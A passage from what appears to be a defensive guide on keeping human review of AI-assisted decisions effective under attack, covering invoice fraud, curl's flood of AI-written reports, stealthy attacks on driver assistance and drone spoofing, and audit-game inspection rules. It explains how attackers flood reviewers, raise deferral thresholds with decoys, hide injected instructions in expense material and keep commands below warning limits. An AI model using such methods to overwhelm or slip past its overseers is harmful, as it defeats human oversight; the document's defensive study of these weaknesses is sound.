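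Reviewers still check carefully, so their catch rate on the invoices they reach may not fall. But an attacker can exploit how the department handles the delay. Honest suppliers start ringing to ask for their money, and a manager may release some invoices without waiting for the check. A fraudster who rings with the same complaint will sound like an honest supplier. If the department pays any invoice that nobody has stopped by Friday, the fraudster can get paid without ringing.

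If the reviewers instead try to keep up, they have an average of 72 seconds for each invoice. At that pace they would only match the average arrival rate, so random variation would still produce long queues. To get utilisation back to 75%, they would have to cut each check to 54 seconds. Suppliers would then get paid on time, and a manager who watches only the queue may see nothing wrong, but the reviewers would spend 36 seconds less checking a false invoice.

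Nobody can say in general how many errors those 36 seconds would have caught. If, for example, the catch rate fell from 80% to 70%, the expected loss from a false €15,000 invoice would rise from €3,000 to €4,500. A department can replace the assumed 70% with its own figure by comparing catch rates at different review speeds. The loss might barely change if reviewers had been spending the last half-minute on formatting, but it could rise a lot if they had been using it to ring the supplier.

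A third response is to make the AI system defer fewer invoices, which shrinks the queue without anyone working faster. But the invoices that no longer qualify for a check go into the routine batch, and an attacker who knows this can use the decoys to get the desk to move the threshold before sending the invoice they want approved. The desk may leave the new threshold in place long after the rush has ended.

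### Repeated login prompts at Uber

Uber's *Security update* (2022) describes a successful attack that used repeated login requests. The attacker had probably bought a contractor's company password on the dark web. Each time the attacker tried to log in, the contractor received an approval request. These requests kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually approved one.

From there, the attacker got into other employees' accounts and gained greater access to several internal tools. Uber reported that the attacker appeared to have downloaded internal messages and information from a tool its finance team used to manage some invoices. Uber was still investigating, but had not seen that the attacker had accessed user accounts or the databases holding sensitive user information.

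The requests led to a wrong decision, but Uber doesn't mention any AI advice in its account. The attacker caused the requests deliberately, but it is less clear whether overload explains the decision. Uber doesn't say how many requests there were, how quickly they arrived or why the contractor accepted one. The contractor may have been worn down, thought the system was malfunctioning or pressed the wrong button.

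Even if repetition doesn't tire people, it gives an attacker more chances. Suppose someone correctly refuses 98% of false login requests. If the attacker sends 50, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

This assumes the responses are independent. A person will do better if they become suspicious after the third request, or worse if they want the notifications to stop. Either way, a good catch rate for single requests gives little protection if the attacker can repeat them without limit and needs only one mistake.

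### AI-written reports to curl

The software project curl shows what overload can do over a longer period. Billions of devices use its free program and library to transfer data over networks. Anyone can report a suspected vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit), and a small team has to decide whether each report is correct.

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that until 2025, about one in six security reports to the curl project described a real flaw. AI tools then made reports almost effortless to write, and the share fell to about one in 20 or 30. One report from May 2025 included a proof of concept and the output of a debugging session, but the function said to contain the flaw didn't exist, and the session was fake. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, admitted that he had wasted far too much time on it.

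The project was then receiving only about two reports a week on average, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), which estimated that a fifth of them were AI "slop". But a report can take hours to disprove, and nobody could safely skip one that looked credible. The project paid up to $10,000 for a critical vulnerability, and Stenberg thought people were sending false reports for the money. If he was right, they weren't trying to overload anyone. The project ended the payments in January 2026.

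Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the false reports have almost disappeared since spring 2026, but that the overload has got worse. The AI tools improved, and people began sending large numbers of mostly accurate reports. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities is back at 15–16%, and many of the others describe real but harmless bugs. By late October the team was getting about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026).

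Accurate reports take longer to assess than obvious nonsense. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) estimate hours to days for each one. At three hours each, ten reports would take 30 hours, or a full working day for almost four people. A filter for false reports would have removed much of the work in 2025, but it would do little to reduce the time spent on accurate ones. The team also cannot ignore the reports, because some describe real vulnerabilities.

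Findings can cost far less to generate than to review, which would help someone who wanted to cause an overload. The same slides quote the security company Contrast Security on an AI scan of a large business application that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Spending half an hour on each would cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times as much as the scan. This is a vendor's example, and a sensible team wouldn't spend half an hour on every finding. Still, an intruder could exploit a similar imbalance in a security operations centre, where analysts sort through automatic alerts, by setting off harmless alarms to hide the one that matters.

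The documented harm at curl is delay and exhaustion, which have also changed how the project handles risk. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that from 26 October 2026 the team asks people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. This lets more people share the work, but it also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. Stenberg calls this unfortunate and says the team saw no way to avoid it. The change was a deliberate trade-off, so it doesn't count as an error caused by overload, but it shows that a large number of honest reports can make an organisation accept a risk it had previously avoided.

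### Overload combined with a wrong recommendation

Neither the Uber attack nor the flood of reports to curl combined deliberate overload with a manipulated AI recommendation, so they can't show how often such attacks happen or how well they work. OWASP's overload scenarios can't show this either.

An incident at curl in November 2026 unintentionally resembled such an attack in some ways. The project had asked to join a service in which Anthropic uses AI to scan important open-source software. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the first result was an automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, many with suggested fixes. The team was already struggling with its queue and now had 45 more recommendations to accept or reject.

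The team confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong. In that case, the maintainers noticed that the AI had mislabeled the safe way of doing something as the unsafe one, and that its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

This is encouraging, but it is a single catch by people who know their code unusually well, and no attacker was trying to make the bad advice look convincing. The count also includes only errors that the team found. Any other recommendation they wrongly accepted would appear among the confirmed findings until someone discovered the mistake.

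A defender can roughly estimate the damage to the invoice desk by treating the delay and the missed errors as separate losses. The extra loss from one false invoice is its value multiplied by the fall in the catch rate. In the earlier example, overload adds 10% of €15,000, or €1,500. If the attacker sends ten such invoices during the rush, the extra loss is €15,000. The cost of delay depends on how many suppliers wait, for how long, and what they needed the money for. A day's delay might cost a large supplier almost nothing but leave a small one unable to pay its staff.

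An estimate shouldn't combine the worst-case delay with the worst-case number of missed errors. Reviewers who keep checking at their normal speed cause more delay but may not miss more errors, while reviewers who rush shorten the delay and miss more. A department that doesn't know how its staff would react should calculate both outcomes and then a mixture, such as reviewers speeding up to 80 seconds per check while the queue still grows. At that speed, the two reviewers could complete 90 checks an hour, and the backlog would grow by 10 an hour instead of 20.

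Overload also has a drawback for a fraudster, because a long queue attracts attention. Someone who wants a few €400 invoices paid can already slip them into the routine batch without decoys. Flooding makes more sense for someone who wants the delay itself, or whose false invoice is too large to pass as routine. This is an inference from the attackers' incentives, and none of the cases tests it. It suggests that after an unexplained rush, the large payments approved during it should be rechecked before the small ones.

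## Checking systems where people have seconds to intervene

A person can take their time reviewing an invoice, but when an AI system controls a car, a wrong output can cause harm, such as a crash into a guardrail, unless somebody acts within seconds. A defender can work out beforehand whether a person could act that fast.

### Two times to compare

The available time runs from the first sign a person could notice to the harm. The response time runs from the same sign to the moment the person's action takes effect:

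response time = noticing + understanding + deciding + acting

If the response time is longer than the available time, the person can't prevent the harm, however conscientious they are. Both times start at the first noticeable sign, which may come well after the attack begins.

Suppose a car on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to keep a safe distance, is travelling 30 metres behind another car at the same speed. An attack makes the rear car accelerate at 2 m/s² while the car ahead holds its speed. The gap closes after √(2 × 30 ÷ 2), or about 5.5 seconds. If the driver could first notice something odd after one second, the available time is 4.5 seconds. The table compares two drivers who brake at 6 m/s². The times for the first four steps are invented, but for the attentive driver they add up to 2.5 seconds, the average reaction time researchers in this field usually assume.

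| Step | Driver watching the road | Driver reading a message |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the gap is shrinking | 0.7 s | 2.7 s |
| Understanding that the car is accelerating by mistake | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Deciding to brake | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Moving a foot to the brake | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Braking until the gap stops shrinking | 1.2 s | Too late |
| Response time | 3.7 s | More than 4.5 s |

The attentive driver avoids the crash with about 14 metres to spare, and could have started braking up to 1.2 seconds later. The distracted driver reaches the brake just as the cars touch, when one is moving nearly 40 km/h faster than the other. A warning could shorten the first step, and one that names the fault could shorten the second. Neither would much reduce the time it takes to move a foot to the brake and slow the car.

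### Attacks timed to the traffic

Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, simulated attacks on OpenPilot, a program that steers a car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. They ran OpenPilot in the driving simulator CARLA and altered its commands to the accelerator, brakes and steering. Their main attack started when traffic conditions made a wrong command most dangerous, and it kept each command within the limits set by OpenPilot's safety checks, such as 2 m/s² of acceleration.

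A hazard meant getting too close to the car ahead, stopping for no reason or leaving the lane.

| Attack | Runs with a hazard | Runs with an accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Random start, lasting 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | 39.8% | 22.9% |
| Random start, lasting 2.5 seconds | 53.5% | 35.8% |
| Chosen start, lasting 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| Chosen start, duration and size | 83.4% | 44.5% |

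The 83.4% clearly reflects the duration of the attacks as well as their timing. Attacks with a chosen start and a random duration caused fewer hazards than longer attacks that began at random. Hazards also differ in seriousness. Of the 1,201 in the last row, 471 came from attacks that involved braking, and none of those led to an accident in the simulation.

The system gave no warning in 1,197 of the 1,201 cases, so warnings barely helped. The forward collision warning never sounded because the attack kept the braking command below the level that triggers it.

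The simulated driver helped against some attacks. When the researchers used larger manipulations, which were easier to notice, the driver prevented 200 of the 240 hazards caused by unwanted acceleration. But the driver's interventions also created 160 new hazards, for example when the car stopped in the middle of a lane. Accidents fell by half, while the total number of hazards fell only from 240 to 200.

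The driver prevented none of the hazards from steering attacks, which took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to develop. OpenPilot's design gives the driver one second to respond before a steering error takes the car significantly off its path, which is too short for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds.

When the manipulations stayed within the permitted limits, the simulated driver prevented only one hazard across all the attack types. It reacted only to warnings and to values above set limits, and the attack stayed below those limits. Slow reactions can't explain the result, because the acceleration attacks took five seconds on average to become hazardous. A real person watching the road might have seen the car ahead getting closer.

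### Simulated drivers and real ones

The simulated driver in these studies detects a programmed sign within a hundredth of a second and acts exactly 2.5 seconds later. Unlike a person, it is never distracted by a phone, and its attention doesn't decline during an hour of uneventful driving. But it does worse than a person when something happens that the researchers didn't program it to detect. Later versions also react to a short following distance, but only when the gap is less than about a car's length.

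In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) varied the driver's reaction time in simulations where the driver was the only defence. The attacks gave a newer version of OpenPilot false readings of the distance to the car ahead, the curve of the road, or both. Against false curve readings, a driver who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of accidents, and one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. Against false distance readings, the same delay reduced the share only from 53% to 42%. The share didn't fall steadily with each extra half-second, so small differences may be due to chance.

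An accurate average response time can still mislead a defender. If harm comes 2.5 seconds after the first sign and drivers take 2.5 seconds on average to respond, many will be too late. The catch rate is the share of people who respond in time, and calculating it requires the full distribution of response times, including those of distracted people.

Taking over also continues after the driver first intervenes. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examined how real drivers intervened when using assistance systems. Their braking peaked soon after they took over and then declined, but their steering activity stayed high for several seconds as they corrected the car's position. *Driver-WM* (2026), which presents a model for predicting drivers' movements, argues that two drivers with the same predicted takeover time may behave differently. One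 may regain control smoothly while the other hesitates or overcorrects. A camera that confirms the driver is attentive doesn't show how well that driver will regain control.

Simulator studies with real people can measure some of this safely. For example, *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) gave student pilots false satellite positions and recorded their reaction times, gaze and perceived workload.

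### People checking where a drone is

Drone operators often have longer to respond. Many drones navigate by satellite, and an attacker can transmit false signals that lead them off course. Automatic detectors can catch large discrepancies between sensors. However, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (2019) that an attacker can escape detection by compromising enough sensors and adding small errors gradually. They therefore ask the operator to compare the drone's camera picture, which shows its actual location, with its reported position on a map.

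The team tested this with 36 people in a simulator. Each person flew two 18-minute missions, one with three drones and one with six, while avoiding danger zones and counting road junctions in the camera images. During the missions, 15 messages warned that a drone might be under attack, and eight of these were true. Participants recognised 78% of the real attacks and correctly dismissed 84% of the false alarms, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8.

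Increasing the workload from three drones to six had no statistically significant effect on how well people detected attacks, but damage from danger zones more than tripled. People seem to have kept up the check that they were prompted to do and neglected a task that had no prompt. A defender who measured only the detection rate would have concluded that six drones were as manageable as three.

Across 641 checks, Elfar and colleagues found that error rates varied modestly with the method of checking, from 15% when people compared road patterns to about 20% when they used terrain or landmarks. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) identified two main strategies that operators used and found no significant difference in how often they led to correct detection.

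Whether the human check improved on the automatic warnings depends on how much worse it is to lose a drone than to recall one needlessly. An operator who believed every warning would recall all eight hacked drones and seven sound ones. With the check, an average participant would recall about six hacked drones and one sound one. The check therefore loses nearly two more drones but avoids about six needless recalls. It is worthwhile only if losing a drone is less than about three times as bad as a needless recall, which is unlikely for an expensive drone on a routine flight.

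Participants in the experiment also never had to notice a drifting drone unprompted, because a warning came 10 to 20 seconds after every real attack began. The warnings followed a schedule instead of coming from a working detector. The results show that people can verify a suspected attack, but not how many slow, undetected attacks they would find on their own.

For attacks that trigger no warning, Elfar and colleagues developed software that plans the drone's route and chooses when to request a check. In their model, the guaranteed chance of a correct check fell as the drone flew further without one. Against the worst possible attacker, the drone needed more than four checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target. More checks mean more work, so the software also has to limit how many it requests.

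Checks only help if people have time to do them. In a separate test, participants chose which of two pictures was less likely to be confused with a third. Some said they had mostly picked the upper picture because they had no time to inspect the lower one, and this group showed no significant preference for the picture from the safer route. Those who said they had enough time did prefer it.

### Defences that work without a person

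When the available time is too short for most people, the system has to prevent the harm by itself. Independent sensors are the best-supported defence in these simulations, though they don't prevent every kind of accident. Chen and colleagues compared several defences by the share of accidents each prevented:

| Defence | False distance | False road curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
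| Emergency braking that uses the tampered data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with independent data | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, command limits and independent emergency braking | 100% | 53% | 52% |

Independent data made emergency braking far more effective against attacks that falsified distances, but it made almost no difference against attacks that falsified curves, because braking can't steer a car back into its lane.

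All the defences together did worse against the combined attack than the driver alone. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to emergency braking overriding the driver's steering. But the driver with command limits and no emergency braking prevented only 38%, so the braking can't be the whole explanation. An organisation should test its defences together, since one that works well alone may interfere with another.

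The 100% figure is also specific to that simulation. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, tested an attack that made the car ahead seem further away than it was. When emergency braking used the same tampered camera, the attack caused a hazard in 82.6% of runs, the same rate as with no emergency braking. When emergency braking had an independent camera, the rate was 48.7%. The attack changed the car's speed so gradually that the brakes often came on too late.

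The same researchers tried the attack on a real car, using a dummy vehicle as the car ahead. The collision came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds after the warning, too soon for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react. They also found that combining radar and camera readings didn't prevent collisions. The combined reading is a weighted average, so a false camera reading still shifts it. An independent sensor gives more protection if it can trigger the brakes without confirmation from the tampered sensor.

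Limits on commands can't stop an attacker who stays within them, as Zhou's team did in 2022, but they can give people more time to intervene. In the driving example, if the acceleration limit is 1 m/s² instead of 2, the gap takes 7.7 seconds to close. Even if the first sign comes after two seconds instead of one, the distracted driver can brake with about five metres to spare. However, the car would be slower to join a motorway or pull away from danger. Limits also help less where a small movement can cause harm, such as when a car is already close to the edge of its lane.

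An automatic safe state is a condition the system can enter by itself and in which harm is unlikely even if nobody acts. The right state depends on the situation. Stopping might be safe in an empty car park, but the 2022 simulations show that stopping in a traffic lane can cause a collision from behind. Slowing gradually and pulling over is better if the car can still steer reliably. A drone receiving false satellite data can't safely use that data to fly home, so it needs another way to navigate or a place to land.

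Attackers may also trigger the safe state. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated cars that share sensor data, with one car sending false data. This made the other car brake needlessly on 9 of 12 roads, cutting its speed by about half within a second. In another scenario, the false data delayed necessary braking in 4 of 10 cases, leaving less than 1.5 seconds before a collision. An automatic detector flagged the attack in all 22 runs, but a defender would also need to know its false alarm rate. An attacker gains less if an alarm makes the car ignore the shared data and continue on its own sensors than if every alarm makes it brake hard.

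The default also matters in slower work. If an automated trading system stops placing new orders when its data sources disagree, the firm may miss some profits, but a trader has time to investigate. At the invoice desk, the safe default is usually to hold a doubtful payment until someone checks it.

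## Deciding which cases get human attention

Holding a doubtful payment only works if someone eventually checks it, and reviewers can't check everything. An organisation needs rules for choosing which cases they check, and because attackers adapt, those rules have to work even after an attacker has figured them out. If the invoice desk checks every invoice above €5,000, for example, a fraudster will send one for €4,900.

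### Stakes and reversibility

A sensible starting point is to spend each minute of review where it prevents the most loss:

loss prevented per minute = chance the output is wrong × loss × catch rate ÷ minutes per check

The table uses invented figures for the invoice desk, with a catch rate of 80% throughout.

| Case | Chance it is false | Loss if accepted | Minutes to check | Loss prevented per minute |
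|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of bank details | 1% | €30,000 | 10 | €24 |
| Doubtful invoice for €2,000 | 2% | €2,000 | 1.5 | €21 |
| Routine invoice for €400 | 1 in 1,700 | €400 | 1.5 | €0.13 |

The change of bank details ranks first for human attention, even after counting the ten minutes it takes to call the supplier on the number already on file. The desk currently spends 20 seconds on it.

Reversibility mostly affects when to check. If the desk can undo an action, the check can wait for a quiet hour; otherwise it has to come before the action.

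An attacker will target whichever invoices nobody checks, so routine invoices should get some human review, even though this measure would give them none. The measure would be right if errors were accidental. The table also counts only the loss on the invoice being checked, but finding one false invoice can lead the desk to 49 others.

### The case for automating low-risk decisions

OWASP advises automating low-risk decisions and saving people for high-risk anomalies, and the case for this is strong. The desk would need 15 reviewers working without a break to check all 600 invoices an hour properly. If its two reviewers checked every invoice, they would have 12 seconds for each, including the doubtful ones. Hurried approvals may add very little safety, and in Anthropic's test an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

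Automation can also make it harder to flood reviewers with requests. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker hides instructions in material that an expense-claims system reads. The system then sends reviewers thousands of low-priority requests, and the reviewers approve large fraudulent claims along with the rest. If software settled the low-priority requests, they would never reach the reviewers. The case for automation gets stronger as companies prepare to deploy AI agents by the thousands. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) cites that prospect as a reason to look beyond human approval.

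But in another of OWASP's expense-claims examples, an attacker keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent claims. The software flags them at first, then learns to treat them as normal and approves them. If people see only what the software flags, they see fewer of these claims as the attack succeeds.

The two pieces of advice conflict because an attacker can use the rule that protects reviewers from overload to find the route that has no reviewers. I would still automate most routine invoices, but only with controls that work when the risk label is wrong.

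### Limits on sources and running totals

A per-source limit caps the review time one sender can use. Suppose each sender gets at most four individual checks an hour, and any further doubtful invoices from that sender wait behind the first four. An attacker who sends sixteen uncertain invoices an hour would then raise the average wait to less than three minutes, rather than 14, and most of the delay would fall on the attacker's own invoices.

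How well the limit works depends on how the desk defines a source. Email addresses and company names are easy to invent, so counting by verified bank account is better. The desk also has to confirm who sent an invoice before counting it. Otherwise an attacker could use up an honest supplier's allowance by sending invoices in that supplier's name.

OWASP recommends similar quotas for individual AI agents, and thresholds for how often agents can ask people for approval. Its checklist doesn't specify what happens to requests above the threshold. If the agent goes ahead without approval, an attacker can bypass human review by making the agent ask too often.

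Cumulative limits deal with actions that are harmless one at a time. The desk could let routine payments to a new bank account go through until they reach €2,000 in 30 days, then send the next invoice to a reviewer. Five false invoices for €400 each would get through, and the sixth would reach a person. If the reviewer stops it, the attacker gets €2,000 instead of the €20,000 that fifty invoices would have brought, and would need ten accounts to get the full amount. The reviewer should see all six invoices together, since the sixth looks no more suspicious than the first. An AI agent could similarly have a daily limit on how many records it can change or delete.

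### Random checks

Limits don't help much against an attacker with many accounts, so someone also needs to look at a random sample of routine invoices. If the desk checks 5% of them and catches 80% of the false ones it checks, each false invoice has a 4% chance of being caught. The chance that fifty all escape is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.8)^50 = 13%

Checking 5% adds 27 checks an hour, for a total of 87, but the two reviewers can complete only 80. Checking 2% brings the total to about 71, which they can complete, but leaves a 45% chance that all fifty escape.

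The table adds the expected loss from fifty false invoices for €400 each, assuming they all list the same bank account. Catching one then lets the desk stop every payment it hasn't yet made.

| Routine invoices checked | Total checks an hour | Chance that all 50 escape | Expected loss, invoices spread over a month | Expected loss, all in one day and paid that evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100% | €20,000 | €20,000 |
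| 2% | 71 | 45% | €13,600 | €8,900 |
| 5% | 87 | 13% | €8,400 | €2,600 |

The last column shows the value of delaying actions that aren't urgent. Suppliers still get their money the same day, but if a reviewer finds a false invoice at three o'clock, the desk can also stop the false ones from that morning. A delay has little value if no person or automated system checks the actions during it.

Random checks at a 2% rate take about 43 hours of work a month, which costs roughly €1,300 if an hour costs €30. They save about €6,400 when an attacker spreads fifty invoices over a month. The checks therefore pay for themselves if such an attack comes at least once every five months. If they also deter some attackers, they pay for themselves even when attacks are less frequent.

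The desk could catch more false invoices in the same time by choosing which invoices to sample. Suppose 54 of the 540 routine invoices come from new suppliers. Checking 20% of those and none of the others takes as long as checking 2% of all 540, but the chance that fifty false invoices from new suppliers would all go unchecked is about one in 6,000. An attacker who learned this would break into an established supplier's email and send invoices from there, because the desk no longer checks established suppliers' routine invoices.

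### Reserve capacity and extra staff

Checking 2% of routine invoices raises the reviewers' utilisation from 75% to 89%. If they do these checks as the invoices arrive, the average wait rises to more than five minutes, and an attacker needs ten rather than twenty extra doubtful invoices an hour to overload the desk.

It is better for reviewers to do the extra checks in the gaps between urgent cases. They have time for 160 extra checks in an eight-hour day, which is enough for a 2% sample (86 checks) but not a 5% sample (216), however the desk schedules them. About an hour and a half of extra help each day would cover the difference but leave no spare time. A third full-time reviewer would bring utilisation down to 73%.

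On a busy day, a manager will be tempted to skip the random checks, so an attacker could stop them by flooding the desk with work. To prevent this, the desk can hold each sampled invoice until someone has checked it. A flood would then delay a few routine payments, but the checks would still happen.

Surge staffing means bringing in extra reviewers when the workload jumps. With a third reviewer, the desk could clear the backlog of 160 invoices from the earlier example in less than three hours instead of a full day. The desk should call for help when utilisation passes a set level rather than when waits grow, because waits stay short until the spare capacity is nearly gone.

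The extra people need training and access to the software beforehand. They may catch fewer errors than the regular reviewers, so they should take the simpler cases. They usually come from another job, so an attacker could send a flood of doubtful invoices to draw them away from, for example, approving changes to bank details.

### Deferral rules that respond to the queue

Many systems defer a case whenever the AI's confidence falls below a fixed level, even if the reviewers already have more work than they can do. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a rule that also considers the queue of cases awaiting review. They study social media, which has far more posts than people can review. Facebook reported about 15,000 reviewers in 2023 and 60 billion posts each month, or four million per reviewer.

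Their rule sends a post to a reviewer only if the expected harm of leaving the AI's decision in place, multiplied by a chosen weight, is greater than the number of similar posts already waiting. As the queue grows, only more serious or more uncertain posts are added. In simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion.

The rule uses reviewers' time well when posts arrive for ordinary reasons, but Lykouris and Weng don't model an attacker. Someone could submit many doubtful but harmless posts to raise the threshold for human review of similar posts, then submit a harmful one. The system also sends reviewers to the type of post with the longest queue, adjusted for how long that type takes to review, so a flood of one type could draw them away from others.

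Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a similar problem with a language model that answers questions and experts who can correct it. Their system defers an answer if the model's accuracy at that level of confidence is below

1 − cost of one more deferral ÷ cost of a wrong answer

The penalty for deferring a case to an expert includes the extra waiting it causes later. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a wrong answer, and 10 for a deferral when the queue is short or 40 when it is long. The threshold for accepting an answer without review then falls from 90% to 60% as the queue grows. An answer that is 75% likely to be right goes to an expert when the queue is short but is accepted without review when it is long. When the queue is full, the system accepts every answer.

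This system also has to estimate how accurate the model is, and it can do so only from answers that an expert reviews. If it treated a confidence level as reliable too early, it would stop deferring those answers and never get the reviews that would reveal the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it assume low accuracy until enough reviews show otherwise. The invoice desk has the same problem with its routine batch, because staff learn nothing from invoices they don't check.

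Saketos and colleagues prove that a system that has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence performs only slightly worse than one that knew from the start. But the proof assumes that experts are always right and that the model's accuracy at each level never changes. An attacker who learns to make the model give confident wrong answers breaks the second assumption, possibly after the system has stopped checking confident answers.

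### Inspecting against an attacker who knows the rules

Research on audit games assumes that the attacker responds to the defender's inspection plan. In *Audit Games* (2013), the defender can inspect only one of many targets and chooses the probability of inspecting each. The attacker knows these probabilities and picks the best target. The defender also sets the punishment for getting caught. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) gives the defender several inspectors, some of whom lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets.

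In *Get Your Workload in Order*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) turn this idea into a method for choosing which alerts to investigate. Their motivating example is Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff open patient records about 1.8 million times on a working day, triggering more than 30,000 alerts, too many for privacy officers to look at. If the officers always start with the most serious type, a dishonest employee can stick to violations that trigger less serious alerts.

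The method works like this:

1. Group the alerts into types, and use past logs to estimate how many of each type arrive.
2. Set the total time for checks and a maximum for each type.
3. For each possible order of types, calculate the chance that a reviewer would check an attack of each type.
4. Estimate what the attacker would gain from each attack.
5. Choose the probability of using each order so that the attacker's best option gains as little as possible.

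If *p* is the chance of a check, the attacker's expected gain is

(1 − *p*) × benefit − *p* × penalty − cost of the attack

Suppose forty routine invoices an hour trigger one of two alerts, and the invoice desk checks ten of them. Twenty come from new suppliers, and the other twenty have unusual amounts. A false invoice would earn an attacker €1,000 in the first group and €600 in the second. Getting caught costs the attacker €1,000, the price of setting up a convincing fake supplier, and the attack has no other cost.

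| Rule | New suppliers checked | Unusual amounts checked | Attacker's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always start with new suppliers | 50% | 0% | €600 |
| Check five of each | 25% | 25% | €500 |
| Pick the order at random each hour, with new suppliers first two times in three | 33% | 17% | €333 |

Under the last rule, both kinds of attack have the same expected gain, so the attacker can't do better by switching. The reviewers do no extra work, and the desk could run the rule by rolling a die. The rule still works if the attacker knows the odds, as long as they don't know the result for that hour.

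Real problems are harder to solve because the number of orders grows quickly with the number of types. The seven types in the hospital data can be ordered in 5,040 ways. Yan and colleagues therefore start with one order and add others only if they improve the result, while a separate search adjusts the maximum for each type. On a small artificial problem, this method came within about 1% of the best solution when the search took small enough steps.

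Reviewers may not need to check every alert to make attacks unprofitable. In the same problem, which had about 19 alerts per round, the five attackers' combined expected gain was 12.3 with two checks and just below zero with eight. But the penalty for getting caught was about as large as the reward, which is often not true for someone sending false invoices from abroad.

### What the guarantee assumes

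In this example, the method guarantees that an attacker can't expect to gain more than €333, whichever invoice they choose. This guarantee depends on several assumptions.

Reviewers must catch every attack they check. If they catch only 80%, the attacker's expected gain rises to €467. Adjusting the odds for the lower catch rate would reduce it to €422, the lowest the desk could achieve with ten checks.

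The method works only if attackers can't change the number of alerts. Yan and colleagues consider this kind of manipulation extremely unlikely in settings like hospital records, because attackers would lose more than they gained. But anyone can send an invoice to the invoice desk. If an attacker added 20 harmless invoices from new suppliers, the chance of the false one being checked would halve, and the attacker's expected gain would double to €667. The method therefore needs per-source limits to protect it from the flooding discussed earlier.

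In the model, each attacker also makes only one attempt, and the defender has to know roughly what attackers gain and lose. Yan and colleagues report that their policies clearly outperformed simpler ones on the hospital's logs and on 1,000 credit card applications. However, the attackers were simulated, and the researchers say they chose the rewards and penalties for the hospital test ad hoc.

Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, consider a stronger attacker, who sees the current backlog, remembers earlier inspections and can wait for a good moment. They train one neural network to attack and another to defend, then repeatedly train each against the other's best strategies. The resulting defence policy changes with the backlog and is partly random. In tests on fraud and network intrusion, it limited losses better than the alternatives in nearly all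 cases, even when some assumptions about the attacker were wrong. The method still assumes that reviewers recognise any attack they inspect.

Defenders can also try to deter attacks by disclosing information about their inspections. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) describes a two-stage approach in which the defender first assigns inspections and then reveals something about them to the attacker. The desk might tell a new supplier that it may call to confirm an invoice. Honest suppliers lose little from this warning, but attackers will learn to ignore it if the desk never calls.

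### When the queue exceeds capacity

Even with good rules, more cases will sometimes arrive than people can check. The organisation should decide in advance what happens then, because a manager with angry callers and a long queue is likely to choose whatever clears it fastest.

| Response | What an attacker can gain | Who else bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approve unchecked cases | False cases get through | Whoever pays for the errors |
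| Hold them | Delay | Honest people who are waiting |
| Reject them and ask for resubmission | Delay, and another attempt | Honest people who must reapply |
| Offer a reduced service | Less delay, and perhaps small payments | People with unusual cases |

Automatic approval of unread cases gives attackers a reason to send more cases. Suppose 100 doubtful invoices arrive each hour, reviewers check 80 and the desk pays the other 20 unread. Compared with checking every invoice, this raises the chance of accepting a false €15,000 invoice from 20% to 36%, and the expected loss from €3,000 to €5,400. If the attacker sends enough decoys to bring the total to 160, half go unread and the expected loss is €9,000. A rule that pays any invoice nobody has stopped by Friday has the same effect. The rule by Saketos and colleagues, which accepts the AI's answer when the queue is full, also has this effect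 if the answer is to pay.

Holding everything removes that reward, but it helps an attacker whose goal is delay. In the emergency loan example, families with valid claims would wait for money they need now. Rejecting cases clears the queue only until people resubmit, and someone with automated software can do that far more easily than a small supplier can. Limiting resubmissions helps, provided honest people can appeal.

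A reduced service is probably the best compromise for most organisations. The invoice desk could keep paying established suppliers their usual amounts into their usual accounts, and hold any payment that involves a new account, changed details or a large sum until someone has checked it. The loan programme could pay each applicant a small advance after confirming their identity.

Capping the total is a safer way to limit these payments than relying on the usual error rate, because a much larger share of cases may be false during an attack. If the desk allows at most €5,000 a day in unchecked emergency payments, an attacker can take no more than that each day through this route, however many invoices they send. Honest suppliers may still have to wait once the money runs out, so the desk should first pay those who would suffer most from a delay.

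## Designing the check so that people notice errors

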